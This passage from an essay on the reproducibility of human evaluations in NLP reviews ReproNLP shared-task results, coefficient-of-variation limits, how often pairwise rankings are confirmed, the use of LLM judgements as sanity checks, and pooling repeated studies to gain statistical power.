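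*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest tally, covering 26 experiments repeated since 2023. It uses a coefficient of variation to measure how much scores change. This is the spread of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their average, adjusted for small samples. The paper calls a value up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. By those limits, 8 experiments repeated well, 13 moderately and 5 poorly. The coverage experiment scored 28.

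This measure can exaggerate the differences between studies for a text that usually ranks near first. It counts a rank of 1 as 0 and divides the spread by the average, which is then very small. Average ranks of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in three studies would score 61, while 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 would score 10, although the spread is the same.

For a study of explanations, it matters more whether the order of the texts holds up. The 2024 and 2025 overviews describe 22 repeats by partner labs. Eleven confirmed every pairwise ranking in the original study, if the one repeat scored by two methods is judged by the stricter. Together, the 22 repeats confirmed 116 of 154 rankings, or 75 per cent, while chance would have confirmed about half. A published claim that one system beats another is therefore likely to hold up, but such claims fail often enough that a single study shouldn't settle the matter.

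The two most repeatable experiments in the 2025 batch both used a form of best-worst scaling, according to Belz and colleagues. In one, seven people picked the most and least informative of four summaries. When a new group of seven repeated the task, the human-written summary's best-minus-worst score went from 0.26 to 0.25, and the weakest system's went from −0.18 to −0.19. The other experiment asked 120 people which of two texts was closer in meaning to an original. Across all 26 experiments, comparisons between texts repeated better than ratings of single texts, with an average coefficient of 16 against 23.

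Experiments with more raters also tended to repeat better. Thirteen of the 14 with seven or more raters scored below 23. But some small experiments repeated well, including three with only three raters each, and the experiments with many raters often asked simpler questions. Tasks that asked raters to count errors in a text repeated worst. Survey 2 had hundreds of raters, three options and a comparison between texts, the combination that repeated best. These features don't protect it from careless answers, which a second survey on the same platform might have reproduced.

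To help decide which of two contradictory repeats to believe, Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, gave the same tasks to several language models. In each case the models agreed strongly with one another and with one of the two repeats, and disagreed strongly with the other. Belz and colleagues applied the check to three experiments with conflicting results. The check clearly supported the original in two and was inconclusive in the third. They add that the repeat the models disagreed with may have been sound but had unusual raters. I would be even more cautious about using this check for preferences, because models that favor the same style would agree with one another whether or not readers did.

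More human data is the better remedy where researchers can afford it. In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) attribute conflicting results to differences in the raters or texts sampled, as well as to poor practice, and recommend systematic reviews that combine comparable studies. The need is growing because researchers increasingly judge automatic evaluations against human ones (*Illusions of the Gold Standard*, 2026).

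Combining studies also avoids the common mistake of reading a non-significant repeat as a failure. Two surveys that each have 80 per cent power will both find a significant result only 64 per cent of the time, even if the preference is real. Suppose 110 raters judge four triads each and the counterfactual wins 57 per cent of its pairings, but in a repeat of the same size it wins 53 per cent. Each figure has a margin of about 5 points, so the repeat alone is not significant. Pooled, the two give 55 per cent with a margin of 3.5 points, which excludes an even split.
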